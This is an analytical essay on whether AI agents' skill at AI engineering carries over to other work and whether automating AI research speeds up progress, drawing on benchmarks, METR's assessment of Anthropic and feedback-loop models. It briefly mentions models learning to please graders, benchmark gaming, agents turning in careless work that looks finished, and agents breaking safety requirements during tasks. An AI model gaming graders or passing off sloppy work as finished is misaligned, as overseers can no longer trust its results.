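For its November report, OpenAI asked researchers who had the main ideas behind the company's recent models. The researchers responsible for GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all of them. Models helped only to put the ideas into practice.

Pretraining researchers for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two months later, said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one credited Codex with identifying key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training stages and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

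It is hard to know how much weight to give this evidence. People often misremember where an idea came from in a long conversation. Researchers also have reasons to emphasise their own part, and OpenAI, which sells Codex, has a reason to emphasise the agent's. But a company that wanted to exaggerate is unlikely to have reported that people had nearly all of the ideas. Most likely, agents have begun to contribute to ideas in one area of research but are not yet a major source of them.

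OpenAI's researchers also complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce careless work that looks finished. TechRadar reports that agents were weak at planning experiments, writing good software and producing reliable results, and that people had to correct their mistakes. These problems would explain why so much of the remaining human work is checking.

### Whether the work is routine

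Economists call work "routine" if it can be done by following explicit rules, which is a poor description of what agents now do. No one can write down rules for diagnosing a training run that failed overnight, and even monitoring, which is repetitive, requires judgement about which irregularities matter.

"Well specified" describes this work better than "routine" does. Karpathy's experiments had a single score, OpenAI defines its intern as a system that does well-defined tasks, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did the engineering but failed at the part that nobody had specified. Being able to check the result also helps, because an agent can see that an attempt failed and try again, and a person can accept the result without repeating the work.

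But ease of checking doesn't explain everything. Code for running finished models should be relatively easy to check, since one can measure whether the model gives the same answers faster. Yet agents at OpenAI succeeded at only a quarter of these tasks, and did far better at communication, which is harder to check. Agents probably also need the task to be fairly self-contained. Software that serves a large model has to fit many other systems, and some of what an engineer knows about those systems may not be written down. By contrast, an agent could read all 630 lines of Karpathy's code before every experiment.

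The term "well specified" also makes it easier to see what people do. They choose the question, set the measure of success, notice when a result can't be trusted, and approve expensive or risky steps. Pistillo and colleagues think companies have delegated such decisions less than any other part of AI research. Safety review is much more automated. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people look at about 50. However, this review checks for dangerous behaviour, not the quality of the research.

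Agents can solve unfamiliar problems once someone has stated them, which supports the argument from ability more strongly than automating routine work would. But they have so far shown much less ability to find problems or to notice that a stated problem is the wrong one, so the support is weaker than the share of code they write suggests.

People also have to specify less. An engineer directing an agent closely might tell it which file to change and how to test the change. At the "leads" level, the engineer can ask the agent to make training 5% cheaper and let it turn that into tasks with their own goals and tests. At Anthropic, the share of work done at that level grew from under 1% to 26% in six months, which suggests that agents are learning to write some of the specifications themselves. One of the researchers OpenAI interviewed still thought people were better at judging which ideas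 deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

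## Whether skill at AI engineering carries over to other work

The argument from ability works only if the agents' skill at AI engineering is part of a broader ability. In October 2025 Patel raised a puzzle for this assumption. He would have expected a general technology to take over a small task from consultants, then one from accountants, and so on across all office work. Instead, excluding ordinary chatbot revenue, AI companies' revenue from selling access to their models was "dominated by coding".

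AI systems have since spread well beyond programming. People use agents to handle their email and bills, and AI systems have contributed to important mathematics. But agents still do badly at some jobs that look much easier than repairing a failed training run.

### Why coding came first

Karpathy, whom Patel was interviewing, answered that code suits language models unusually well because it is text, there is a huge amount of it to learn from, and programmers had already built tools that an agent can use. For example, existing software shows exactly which lines an agent has changed in a program. Nobody had built an equivalent for presentation slides, which also depend on how they look.

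Patel doubted this was enough, because models also did poorly at purely text-based work. He had tried to get them to rewrite interview transcripts and pick out clips. His friend Andy Matuschak wanted them to write flashcards for spaced repetition, a way of memorising things by reviewing them at growing intervals. Matuschak tried showing the models examples, training them on examples and letting them look up relevant material, but never got cards he was happy with. Karpathy replied that code is more structured than most text, but admitted he didn't have a very good answer.

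Models are easier to train on coding because a computer can check the results. AI companies train their models partly by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts to repair a fault, and four of them pass the program's tests. The training process adjusts the model so that attempts like those four become more likely. If the tests take ten seconds, one computer can check 8,640 attempts a day. A company that wanted to train a model to choose research directions might have to wait six months to learn whether a single choice was good. Flashcards have a milder form of the same problem, since it takes weeks to learn whether a card helped someone remember.

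Companies can ask people, or another model, to grade work that a computer can't check. But people are slow and expensive, and a model may learn to produce whatever the grader likes, even when it isn't good. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is hard to apply to choosing a new research direction.

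If this explanation is right, AI ability should depend on how easy a task is to check as well as on how difficult people find it. Agents have written imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler, either of which would take people weeks or months. Both tasks have detailed specifications and many ways to test the result.

Automatic checking also distorts the measurements. If a computer can grade a task, companies can train models on similar tasks, so the easiest benchmarks to build tend to cover the work models have practised most. Naam calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks. A model could score well on 30 such benchmarks and still be poor at work that only a person can judge.

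### Whether one ability lies behind the scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a general ability contributed to performance in all of them. Similarly, an AI model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at coding and science questions.

Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale even when they have taken different tests. The index treats a model's score on a benchmark as depending on one number for the model and two for the benchmark:

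expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 150 and 170, and both have a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. A model with a capability of 160 should score 73% and 27%.

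If skill at each kind of task were independent of skill at the others, no single number could predict a model's scores like this. The index also roughly predicts METR's time horizons. In 2025, Epoch found a second, smaller pattern that the single number doesn't capture. It named this pattern "Claudiness" because Claude models were strong at working as agents but weaker at mathematics and vision than their overall level would suggest.

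But scores in different fields could rise together even if no common ability underlies them. AI companies hire experts and build training material for law, medicine, mathematics and coding, and they have more money to spend on all of these each year. Newer models might beat older ones in all these fields because companies trained them more on each one.

The forum post *How to game the METR plot* shows how training in one field can look like general improvement. At the time, METR's measurements included only six tasks that took people two to four hours, and most of them came from cybersecurity contests. METR had also published descriptions of its tasks. A company could therefore lengthen its model's measured time horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests, even if the model became no better at other long tasks. METR has since added many more tasks, which makes this harder.

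Two kinds of evidence could help show whether models improve across fields because of a common ability or because companies train them on each field. First, researchers could train a model on a single field and test it on others. If the skills have something in common, its scores should rise in those other fields too. Second, researchers could track progress at work that companies have little reason to train for, such as judging arguments in philosophy. If a common ability is driving progress, models should improve at that work at roughly the same pace as at coding.

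### Experiments with one kind of training

Researchers at the AI company Cohere ran an experiment of the first kind in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024). They trained small language models on text with and without computer code. Adding code improved performance on reasoning problems in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, and on questions about world knowledge by up to 4.2%. These are relative gains, so a model that had scored 50 on reasoning might score 54. Coding performance rose twelvefold.

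So training on code improves models at other tasks, but far less than it improves them at coding. Even a small improvement at other tasks could matter if it grew with the amount of training. The largest of these models had 2.8 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), which is very small by current standards, and larger models might benefit more or less.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan and colleagues, 2025) looked at a later stage of training. It tested more than 20 publicly available models that developers had tuned for reasoning, and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not gained much elsewhere. The researchers then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, using different methods. Copies that learned by imitating worked solutions often got worse at unrelated tasks, while copies that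 learned from their own attempts, through reinforcement learning, generally improved in other fields too. Imitation changed the model's internal workings much more, which may be why it damaged existing abilities.

The training method that depends on checkable answers also transferred best, which complicates the account of uneven ability. Training a model only on mathematics and code might therefore slightly improve its legal reasoning. But the tests of transfer mostly had answers that a computer could mark, and getting better at multiple-choice science questions after practising mathematics is a smaller step than getting better at negotiation.

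### Professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations, including nursing, law, engineering and film editing. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks and completed them, taking about seven hours per task on average. Other professionals in the same field then compared a model's work with the human's without knowing which was which. In September 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of cases. OpenAI reported about 71% for a newer model that December.

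This breadth is impressive and hard to explain by skill at programming. But each task came with clear instructions and the necessary files, and ended with a single piece of work. Nursing also involves noticing problems without being told to look for them, such as when a patient says he is fine but looks grey.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 complete projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and game development. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. An agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

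GPT-5 matched or beat professionals about 39% of the time on GDPval but completed under 2% of the freelance projects. Many of the projects required agents to work with video, sound or three-dimensional models, and agents often delivered damaged or incomplete files. These figures are about a year old and almost certainly understate what current agents can do. They are still a reason not to assume that an agent that succeeds at well-prepared pieces of a job can do the whole job.

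### Errands and computer use

ShellBench, a November 2026 benchmark, tests agents on everyday chores. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* relays TechCrunch's report that the benchmark's designers drew on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with real agents. The agents work with emails, calendars, receipts, spreadsheets and chats, some of which are outdated or fraudulent. The leading agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it attempted each task three times under identical conditions and succeeded all three times on fewer than half of them.

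Some of the failures involved things a person would be expected to notice without being told. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of attempts. In another, they recommended paying a bill twice or paying the wrong amount in 40.3% of attempts. People make mistakes like these too, but parents forget to collect a child far less often. About 10% of the attempts that reached a correct result still broke a safety requirement, so a test that checked only the result would have missed these violations.

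UA.News also reports that scores depended on the harness, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. One of Meta's models succeeded 56% of the time with one harness and 38.1% with another. The choice of model usually mattered more, though.

Computer use also shows how quickly an apparent weakness can shrink. The original OSWorld benchmark consisted of simple jobs on an ordinary computer screen that took people a median of about 112 seconds. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reported that people succeeded at about 73% of them and the best AI systems at a little over 40%. By early 2026, leading models roughly matched people on a corrected version of the test.

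Scores on tests of long computer tasks depend on how the designers award points. Suppose an agent books a business trip in ten steps and has an independent 95% chance of getting each step right. It would average 95% under partial scoring, which gives credit for every correct step, but about 60% under full scoring, which counts only completely correct trips. The full score matters more to a traveller, who needs both a flight and a hotel. Partial scores are better for showing early progress, because a system could improve at individual steps for years before it completed a whole task.

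The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) described AI capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems able to answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggling to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in longer tasks.

### A theorem and a laboratory

The most striking result outside AI engineering is in mathematics. Zvi reports in *AI #196* (November 2026) that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It was originally 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

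If the proof stands, it is very strong evidence that AI can contribute to intellectual work at the highest level, which could hardly be called routine. It is much weaker evidence that skill at engineering carries over, because AI companies train their models directly on mathematics. The subject matter is very different from that of AI engineering, but a model can learn both in a very similar way, since Lean can check an attempted proof just as tests check a program.

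In the same newsletter, Zvi writes that AI systems "remain remarkably bad" at writing. This is one demanding reader's judgement. A shortage of text can't explain the weakness, because language models are trained on more prose than anyone alive has read. But there is no reliable way to check by computer which of two essays is better, and we would expect that to matter if much of the progress in AI came from rewards that can be checked.

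Laboratory biology requires physical skills that AI models can only describe, as well as knowledge that they have. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of procedures. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

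The group with AI did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks. When growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, although this difference could also be due to chance. So few people finished the whole sequence that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also measured how much the models helped beginners, who had to know what to ask and carry out the answers themselves. The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial can't show how much newer ones would help.

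### How time horizons vary between fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares rough estimates of AI systems' time horizons in different fields. METR's original tasks came from software and research and took people between one second and 16 hours, and the paper used other benchmarks to estimate horizons elsewhere. In early results, horizons were roughly similar for software, mathematics contests, science questions and understanding video, but about 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen. An AI system that could do programming tasks that take people an hour and a half might therefore have managed only on-screen tasks that take them about a minute.

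Time horizons differed more between fields in length than in growth rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that horizons grew exponentially in other fields too, and that METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If two horizons double every four months and one is 100 times shorter, it lags by between six and seven doublings, or a little over two years. AI can therefore be much less capable in one field than in another and still be only a few years behind there, provided that both trends continue. A common ability would produce parallel trends, but so would steadily rising spending in every field.

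In November 2026 METR published a larger set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The new tasks include much longer ones and some with no clear right answer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach a month of work in another seven or eight months.

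Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The designs have improved, however. METR described the best models of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" at designing tests and Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Both accounts may be right if a borderline result doesn't count as clearing the bar, or if a design has to be well above it to be useful. Over that year, the checkable tasks that models could complete grew from hours to a week in length, while their test designs went from bad to borderline.

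This evidence comes closer than most benchmarks to distinguishing a common ability from separate training in every field. Grading philosophical arguments is a particularly good case, because AI companies would earn very little from a model that did it well. The result for test design is harder to interpret, because companies that want to automate AI research have a strong incentive to train models to design tests. The improvement may therefore come from direct practice.

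Part of the models' shortfall might reflect a difference in taste, since philosophers disagree with one another about which arguments are good. METR's researchers were also judging whether the test designs were useful to METR, so a person who had never worked there might do badly too.

### What kind of generality this is

Training on enormous amounts of text probably gives models a broad base of moderate ability, and reinforcement learning then raises their ability far above that base in some fields, mostly those where a computer can check the answers. This fits the evidence better than the idea that companies are building a separate skill for each field, since adding code to a model's training also improves its reasoning in ordinary language. It also fits better than the idea of a single ability behind everything, which wouldn't explain why a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis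 may still write badly or forget the school run.

AI engineering is one of the fields where AI performance has been raised, so an agent's success there is a poor guide to how well it will do elsewhere. Breadth has to be tested directly, and direct tests show a lot of it. AI can now produce work in dozens of professions that experts often can't distinguish from a colleague's, which no earlier software could do. Under a definition of AGI that requires competence at most cognitive tasks, this breadth is much stronger evidence of progress than the share of code that AI writes.

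Perfect transfer would be an unfair standard, since people don't meet it either. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth found in 1901 that practice at one mental task often did little to improve performance on others that seemed similar, and many excellent programmers write dull prose. But people can learn a new job from ordinary instruction and a few corrections from a manager. Most of the benchmarks here measure skills a model already has, so they can't show whether it could learn a new job this way.

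Companies might close many of the gaps without any transfer, by learning to grade each kind of work and training on it. Chollet would count the result as skill, not intelligence. Rapid improvement at work that nobody had found a way to grade automatically would be a clearer sign of general ability. But measuring that requires human judges, and Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

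## Whether automation speeds up AI progress, and whether the speed-up feeds itself

The argument from acceleration depends on automation making AI progress faster, not on skill at AI engineering carrying over to nursing or essay writing. For an intelligence explosion, the faster progress must also produce AI systems that speed up research again.

### Why faster work may not mean faster progress

Suppose AI makes a research team ten times faster at 80% of its work and doesn't help with the rest. A job that used to take 100 hours now takes 8 hours for the first part and 20 for the second, so the team finishes about 3.6 times faster. If AI speeds up a share *s* of the work *k* times, the general formula is:

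speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI instantly did 80% of a project that takes a team 100 hours, the team would still need 20 hours for the rest, so it could finish at most five times faster. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a computer gains from extra processors.

Experiments also limit the speed-up, because they need computing power. If a team spends ten weeks of a 20-week project working and the other ten waiting for experiments to run, making its work 3.6 times faster cuts the working time to 2.8 weeks but leaves the waiting time unchanged. The project then takes 12.8 weeks, which is only about 1.6 times faster.

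The formula assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, but researchers adapt when part of their work gets faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) relays an Anthropic researcher's account that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more of them. Researchers who are short of chips can also adapt by thinking harder about which experiments to run.

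It is difficult to tell from the amount of code how much automation speeds up AI research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, agrees that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. But he argues that if a line of code is worth as much as before, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He notes that others at METR disagree.

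The eightfold figure is odd if every result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If AI wrote the code instantly, the researcher could spend all their time on the other work and produce twice as many results, using twice as much code. An eightfold increase would require coding to have taken seven eighths of their time. Otherwise, people must be using more code for each result, and some of it may be worth little. In the comments on Kwa's note, a reader describes testing more product ideas than before, and more cheaply, while finding good ones about as often.

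### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring progress directly avoids these inferences. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt by an outside group. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic for just over 11 weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

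Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents over time. METR worked from records and interviews. Brinsa reports that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

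The unreleased models affect this estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier estimated the acceleration at 1.7 in a document published with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi points out that, with only the public models, one could say Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. A single jump would matter much less than a lasting change in the rate, and the newer models make a lasting change more plausible.

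The confidence interval leaves out a lot of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR's overall conclusion, that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast, therefore also relied on judgement and on evidence it could not publish. Most but not all of the team agreed with it.

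METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's part had grown since. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If the pace has risen only 1.3-fold, AI alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast.

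Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's speed is different from a company's. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had already criticised the company's survey of how staff used its models, because the sample was small, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's previous research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

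But a 12-fold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be correct. In the 20-week project above, a team that worked 12 times faster would finish its own part in under a week but still wait ten weeks for the experiments. The whole project would go about 1.85 times faster.

### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR says it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that removing the material made METR's work harder to check.

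METR handled this about as openly as it could. It said where its conclusions depended on missing evidence and warned that readers would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. It also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

Zvi thinks METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which counts slightly in its favour because it makes confirmation bias less likely.

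The acceleration may also reflect Anthropic catching up with other developers. When METR included models from every developer, it got an acceleration of only 1.4. Suppose, for example, that the leading companies' models gained ten points a year on the index while Anthropic's gained eight, and that Anthropic's yearly gain then rose to 15. Anthropic would have accelerated by a factor of 1.9, but its new pace would be only 1.5 times the leaders' old one.

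METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up, since its progress was relatively slow before late 2025. METR also considers another explanation, that companies differ in how closely they tune their models to benchmarks. The figure for all developers is weaker in one respect, because METR had no comparable access to unreleased models at other companies. Catching up would explain only part of the acceleration, so 1.4 deserves serious weight alongside the better-known 1.9.

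Growth figures for a whole industry can also be misleading. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of AI companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time he wrote. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Much of the change came from Anthropic making up more of the total, which would have raised the combined rate even if neither company had started growing faster. Similarly, an index of the best models can speed up because a fast-improving company has taken the lead.

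Higher spending might also explain some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but a company can also spend more on experiments, staff, data and running AI agents. If Anthropic is getting more research done largely by running many more agents, AI is still the cause, but the gain would depend on how long the company could keep raising its spending or how quickly agents became cheaper. Todd points out that revenue from better models pays for more computing power, which helps to produce still better models. This is also a feedback loop, but it depends on sales and chip manufacturing, so it is slower than one that improves software alone.

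Computing power can raise benchmark scores more directly by letting a model think longer about each task. If a model solves twice as many problems by spending a hundred times as much on each, its score overstates its improvement, at least for a company that wants to run millions of copies as researchers. METR could examine this effect because its data included how much agents spent on benchmark tasks, but readers of the public version can't tell how much of the rise in scores came from extra spending on each attempt.

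### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of its models, includes a test for when AI is dramatically speeding up research. As Cotra summarises the version that took effect in July 2026, the test has two conditions. Overall progress in capabilities must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, or Anthropic must expect it to be. AI's automation of the research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

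In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. A private version, which METR also read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

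METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its share-offering document in early November, Anthropic disclosed only that it might soon meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

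Her reading is reasonable but not certain, because the two comparisons use different baselines. Anthropic's threshold refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If it was, progress could have doubled from that average and still be less than twice the fastest earlier rate. The measurement is also too imprecise to settle whether the number is slightly above or below two, since reasonable assumptions produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

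In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood relative to the policy. The most useful thing it could include is enough of the redacted measurements for outsiders to see how much the answer depends on the choice of baseline.

### How fast the researchers must be working

Cotra's estimate that doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to work about ten times faster comes from three steps.

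The first concerns *effective compute*, a measure of progress that multiplies the computing power used in training by gains in how efficiently software uses it. Suppose training compute and software each used to contribute one doubling in some period, so effective compute doubled twice. At twice the pace, it would double four times in the same period. If growth in training compute hasn't changed, it still contributes one doubling, so software must contribute three and progress three times as fast as before. If software had been responsible for two thirds of the earlier progress, it would have to progress 2.5 times as fast. After allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

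The second step is that researchers need experiments as well as ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, and uses a standard economic model in which:

rate of software progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, because the rate is proportional to the square root of labour. This gives her a range of four to nine.

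Finally, faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need more help than when the acceleration began. This is how she arrives at roughly ten. She compares it to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to each researcher having a team of ten, because people in teams have to coordinate and often can't divide the work.

The second step is the most fragile because it assumes equal weights. Tripling the rate would take about five times as much labour if labour's weight were 0.7, and about 39 times as much if it were 0.3. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain and says it matches the staff's 12-fold figure surprisingly well. But the match is only weak confirmation, because METR gives the staff polls very little weight as evidence.

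Her model also differs from Amdahl's law in that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments, although it takes more and more of it. In the 20-week project, faster thinking could not reduce the ten weeks of waiting, so the project could never go more than twice as fast. In Cotra's model, researchers can choose experiments more carefully, find faults before using the chips, and learn more from small models. People who expect an intelligence explosion have to believe that this substitution continues a long way, while those who think some questions require a large training run expect it to stop early.

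METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This somewhat supports the first group, but METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

### When a speed-up feeds itself

Even a large speed-up can be temporary, because research problems get harder, as they did in chip design. The speed-up feeds itself only if AI improves faster than the problems get harder.

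Economists often represent this difficulty with a single number, *r*. Suppose that each time the total amount of research ever done on AI software doubles, the quality of the software doubles *r* times. "Quality" here means how much research AI can do on a fixed number of chips, so software of twice the quality does twice as much research in a day. If AI does all the research, one can work out how long each doubling of quality takes:

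1. To double the software's quality, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). That factor is about 1.41 if *r* is 2, and about 2.69 if *r* is 0.7.
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before it.
3. The AI systems now work twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling, so the time needed is half of that.

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last one

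If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2. If this continued, any number of doublings would fit into about three and a half years, which is impossible in practice, so some limit would have to slow the doublings. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so the first four take 12, 16, 22 and 29 months. The AI keeps improving itself, but more and more slowly. The dividing line is *r* = 1, where every doubling takes the same time.

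This calculation leaves out a great deal, and most of the omissions make an explosion look easier than it would be. It holds the number of chips fixed, though companies keep buying more, which would speed up both series. It assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful research, though many would try the same ideas. It also assumes that experiments never have to wait for chips and that training runs have no minimum length. Finally, it keeps *r* constant, although *r* would presumably fall as software approached the best that the chips could run.

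The assumption that AI does *all* the research matters just as much. In the example where AI works ten times faster at 80% of the job, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 3.6 times. If the AI becomes twice as fast again but people still do the other 20%, the speed-up rises to 4.2 times, an improvement of just 17%. The next doubling of quality would then take about 1.2 times as long as the last, even if *r* were 2, a value at which progress would accelerate if AI did all the research.

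If AI also took over half of the remaining human work, it would do 90% of the job, and the speed-up would rise from 3.6 to 6.9. The next doubling of quality would then take about 0.73 times as long. So while people still do part of the research, the feedback depends heavily on whether AI keeps taking over more of it. At Anthropic, the share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to 26% in six months. Zvi quotes Todd's extrapolation that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. But people still supervise the research that Claude leads, and Anthropic recorded no fully autonomous work.

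### Estimates of the feedback

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, has published some of the most detailed estimates of *r*. In 2025 its researchers Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, for the moment when AI has fully automated AI research. The central value is just above the dividing line, and means that each doubling of quality takes 0.89 times as long as the last. At 0.4 each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it would take 0.61 times as long. They gave around a 60% chance that automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

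The range is wide partly because people have to estimate *r* from past data. If total research effort doubled twice and software efficiency doubled three times in the same period, *r* would be 1.5. But AI companies were also buying far more chips for experiments, which helped researchers find new methods. With a fixed number of chips, the same researchers might have found fewer. There is no direct evidence of what AI researchers would achieve if their numbers grew much faster than their computing power, because this has never happened.

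Naam, by contrast, does not expect an explosion. He estimates that today's loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts it between 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining. He distinguishes five kinds of AI self-improvement. In the first, AI makes human researchers more productive. In the next three, it becomes more autonomous but still faces diminishing returns. Only the fifth produces accelerating returns and runs away. He thinks the field has made real progress on the first two, and he expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but he doubts that it would lead to the fifth without a major conceptual breakthrough.

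Much of Naam's evidence concerns how little agents can do alone. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Forethought's range describes what would happen after full automation. Someone could accept that today's loop is weak, as he argues, and also expect it to sustain itself once people are no longer needed. The disagreement is about how fast diminishing returns would set in at that point, and the performance of today's agents is little evidence of that.

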